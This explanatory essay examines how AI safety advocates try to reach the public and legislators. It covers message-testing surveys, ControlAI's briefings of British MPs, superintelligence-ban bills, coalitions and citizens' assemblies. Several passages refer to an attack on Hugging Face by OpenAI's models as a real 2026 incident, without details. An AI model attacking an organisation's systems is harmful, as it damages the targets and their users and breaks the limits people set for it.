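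It should become clearer in 2027 whether anyone can steer a movement. If Democrats offer a bill that lowers electricity costs and protects workers but leaves out safety tests, Irreplaceable and its partners will have to decide whether to support it. Researchers could also ask people who joined over data centres or jobs whether they would call a legislator about frontier models, and ask them again a year later.

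### Who should decide

Part of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on all these facts. Sherman objects that AI companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that people with no voice can't expect a solution that benefits them. Someone who holds this view would treat evidence that a movement produced a clumsier law as a reason to organise better, not to leave the public out.

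Leicht says the democratic objection worries him greatly. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and should judge the results afterwards. He would give those representatives until at least the 2028 presidential election to work in relative quiet. He also suggests that AI groups on both sides could encourage this by using their political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else.

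That is a lot to ask of voters, because companies usually do best when few people are watching. It also assumes that voters can still correct a mistake in 2028. Some of the people who marched in London in November fear that AI could far exceed human ability within a year or two, and they see no point in waiting to give their judgment when it may be too late.

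## How can AI safety advocates reach people outside their field?

AI safety advocates can usually interest strangers more easily by talking about jobs or children than about extinction. One small group in Britain has nevertheless won over scores of politicians by warning them directly about extinction, though the government has rejected the ban the group wants. There is little evidence yet that either approach gets large numbers of people to keep acting on the issue.

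### Starting with everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should start with harms people already see around them. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction put people off. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of very fast AI progress sound unrealistic. They also pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI.

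One possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it also suggests that people might take an AI catastrophe seriously once they had seen a smaller one.

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Respondents also placed themselves on 15 scales between opposing statements, and a statistical model sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups.

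Trippenbach and colleagues think two of these groups are especially promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, often join protests and fear for their own white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and richer, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about society than about their own work. The two groups include about 51 million people in the five countries. Focusing a campaign on them could save effort, but World Guardians lean progressive, so recruiting them first might make the cause look partisan.

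That October, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall.

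A simple way to score such a test is to subtract the share of times people picked a message as worst from the share of times they picked it as best. A message picked as best 35% of the time and as worst 15% of the time would score +20. But people pick one best and one worst message in every question, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero. A message can therefore score badly just because the others are better, even if it would persuade many people on its own.

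Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared a lot about work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the problem to politics. The messages about children scored more consistently across different wordings.

Saying that a message would make you act is weak evidence that you will, because saying so takes little effort. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, Social Change Lab planned to measure real actions too. Its randomised trial of March 2026 covered 3,467 British adults. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 100 for environmental harms and 58 for job losses. (The American test had no environmental messages.) More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than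 a stated intention, but signing just after reading about AI for a study doesn't show that someone would attend a hearing six months later.

### What makes a catastrophe believable

Some critics of the AI safety community complain instead that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none.

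The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

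Advocates can therefore talk about both kinds of harm without worrying much that one will distract listeners from the other. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of a legislature, which has limited time to spend on bills.

Hearing about a real AI incident seems to make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In August it described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and warnings about future risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

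The August script began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the attack, possible catastrophes, and finally specific rules. Conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular measures, such as incident reports and an emergency off switch. In July, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, advocates can get people to agree without convincing them of extinction risk, though they may need to convince them of it to get them to act.

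Engagious does not say how many people took part, and because it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, the attack may not explain all of the improvement. Participants also found the optimistic case for AI weak, but the industry might make a stronger case than the one in a safety campaign's test script.

The surveys in which extinction came last all predate the attack on Hugging Face, so warnings about extinction might do better now. The rush to join PauseAI UK in September 2026 suggests they would.

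A longer explanation may help too. In March 2026, 89 people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%. But the starting estimate of 50% suggests that many of them were already familiar with the subject.

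### Telling legislators about extinction

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks AI safety organisations have been too tactful. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he argues that most legislators have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. He thinks they are easy to persuade, because they already want to stay alive. The hard part is getting their attention, informing them and finding something each of them can do. Alfour also considers it dishonest to believe in extinction risk and not make that clear to politicians.

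ControlAI's staff brief legislators one at a time, then ask them to sign a public statement. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026 about three staff, starting with no contacts, had collected 125 signatures from British politicians in 16 months. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterward. Members of a group that works with ControlAI produced the assessment, which acknowledges this conflict of interest.

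ControlAI has also worked abroad. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the total by March 2026 at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It also says the group's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three.

| Campaign | Support from politicians | Time | Main method |
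|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | Private briefings |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing |

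ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, twice as many as Zero Hour. Counting only MPs, it gained about 35 a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. ControlAI had the harder task in one respect, because few people had heard of superintelligence when it started, while the other campaigns took up familiar issues. The Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, so it is better evidence that public pressure works than that private briefings do.

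Emails from the public have had little visible effect so far in ControlAI's own campaign. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings led to about one signature for every two politicians. Emails may still show legislators that voters care, as the calls in the Michigan experiment presumably did.

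An MP's signature on ControlAI's statement can mean very little. One critic who replied to Alfour's essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one had spoken publicly about the dangers of superintelligence. The critic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about AI chatbots that February, so some of ControlAI's supporters may just dislike AI in general. The statement is also easier to sign because it asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but not a ban.

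ControlAI has since moved from raising awareness to arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence, as its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

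*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and seek an international agreement. The former Labour MP Luciana Berger is leading the campaign in the Lords, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Vague unease is much less likely to lead a politician to support a ban than to sign the original statement, so Alfour seems to have been right that many politicians would listen.

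But the government doesn't support the bill, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. ControlAI has mostly persuaded politicians who can't make the government act. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one.

Sobel also makes the case for regulation on everyday grounds. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a broad AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers, partly so that people know when AI affects decisions about them. Politicians can evidently raise both extinction risk and ordinary harms.

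In the United States, stronger proposals have appeared too. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the ban's sponsors also envision a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Congress had three other serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models: the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws. ControlAI briefed many congressional offices, but other groups did too, and the attack on Hugging Face made the subject urgent, so nobody can say how much ControlAI's briefings contributed.

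### Unions, churches, parents and creators

Transformer suggests that the AI safety community warned people about AI before it had built a broad coalition to turn their anxiety into political action. Organisations that already have members could help, because people are more likely to listen to a union representative or pastor they know than to an unfamiliar AI researcher.

Unions have the clearest results. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from making writers use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The union can enforce these terms against the studios, but they don't apply to the companies that build AI.

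Churches can reach politicians who distrust AI safety groups. In May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. There is no clear sign that the letter changed his policy.

Parents helped pass California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. One of them, Megan Garcia, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to suicide in 2024 after he became attached to a chatbot. She sued its maker, Character.AI, and campaigned for the bill. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

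Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about such deaths will also lead to safety tests before release and independent audits, which could protect people from catastrophic risks. They accept that politicians might stop at something smaller, such as age limits. That is roughly what happened in California, where legislators cut outside audits from SB 243, and Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the day he signed SB 243.

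Joint events can at least bring in more people. According to PauseAI UK, around 300 people marched through London's King's Cross in February 2026, with equal numbers from PauseAI and Pull the Plug. Working together may have doubled the turnout.

Online creators can reach far larger audiences, and the Frame Fellowship trains them to explain AI risk, but their effect is harder to measure. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared AI safety video-makers by multiplying the minutes people watched by scores for the audience, the accuracy of the explanation and the message, and dividing by the cost. For example, a $20,000 video watched for a million minutes, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, would earn 400,000 adjusted minutes, or 20 per dollar. If a different judge scored its accuracy at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the result would halve even though the viewing time was the same.

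Political consultants test videos more rigorously, but they do it to win elections. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages about other topics did. A video that raises support for Democrats doesn't necessarily raise support for AI rules, and it may make Republicans less willing to support those rules.

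There seems to be no published test of whether local groups, such as the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, make people more likely to act. Such a group could run one on a small budget. If 40 congregations and union branches were willing to host a talk, the group could randomly choose 20 to visit first, then send all 40 the same invitation to call a legislator and count the calls from each. With only 40 congregations and branches, the test would detect only a large effect, but a small one might not justify the time spent giving talks.

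### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly lets ordinary people question experts and work out their own recommendations. It can show what people want once they understand the choices, which a poll can't do when most respondents have never heard of the law in question.

The People's Panel on AI met during Britain's AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, organised it in several steps:

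- **Recruitment.** A specialist organisation used random selection to find 11 people with a mix of backgrounds.
- **Briefing.** The members learned the basics of AI, then followed a week of public talks alongside the summit and put questions to speakers.
- **Discussion.** Professional facilitators helped them compare what they had heard and agree on priorities.
- **Result.** The panel made seven recommendations, including a global body to govern AI, a larger role for citizens in British decisions, and help for people who lose their jobs to AI.
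- **Use by government.** The members presented their conclusions at the end of the week, but ministers had no duty to respond, and the governments at the summit had already issued their joint declaration.

Belgium's government held a larger panel of 60 randomly selected people, who met over three weekends between February and April 2024. It also came late for the main decision, since the European Parliament approved the AI Act that March. An assembly can influence policy when politicians agree to consider its advice before they decide, as they did in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion there, a parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change the next year.

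Advocates can't assume that people who learn more about AI will come to share their fears. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A deliberative poll asks people the same questions before and after a discussion and compares their answers with those of a control group. On average, participants came away more positive about AI. The discussion was about how chatbots should behave, so the result is weak evidence about views of catastrophic risk.

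### Whether to correct an ally

Advocates who attend meetings about data centres will often hear that every AI prompt uses a bottle of water. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.26 millilitres, so a half-litre bottle would cover about 1,900 prompts. The estimate excludes water used to generate the electricity, but even at ten times that figure, a bottle would cover about 190 prompts.

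An advocate who wants these people's help has reasons to let the mistake pass. A stranger who corrects them in public may look like a spokesman for the developer. The mistake also may not affect their main point, because a big data centre can strain a small town's supply even if each prompt uses very little.

There is a case for AI safety advocates to speak up when a false claim helps their cause. They ask people to believe something alarming that those people can't check for themselves, so a reputation for accuracy matters more to them than to most campaigners. If they know a claim is false and benefit from it, they are also taking advantage of the people who believe it. Alfour's argument for being open about extinction risk implies that advocates should be open about AI's water use too.

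Research on fact-checking suggests that correcting false claims may do less harm than advocates fear. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and found none where the correction reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. In a related study with Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, fact-checks of Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without reducing their support for him. Opponents of a data centre may accept a corrected figure and still oppose the building. An advocate could also suggest a better question, such as how much water the site will draw on the hottest day of the year.

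Advocates' own messages need the same care. One script that Blue Rose Research presents as an example claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, says the figure has no credible basis and accuses Blue Rose of measuring how well a false claim wins votes. ITIF also says the survey buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. That complaint is weaker, because on another question in the same survey, about AI's long-term effect on society, 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic.

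One commenter on Alfour's essay made a similar accusation against ControlAI, calling its earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspecting that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended the campaign's arguments about fraud and sexual abuse. Even an accurate campaign about deepfakes would mislead people if its organisers cared mainly about extinction and hid that, and supporters who found out later might reasonably wonder what else they hadn't been told.
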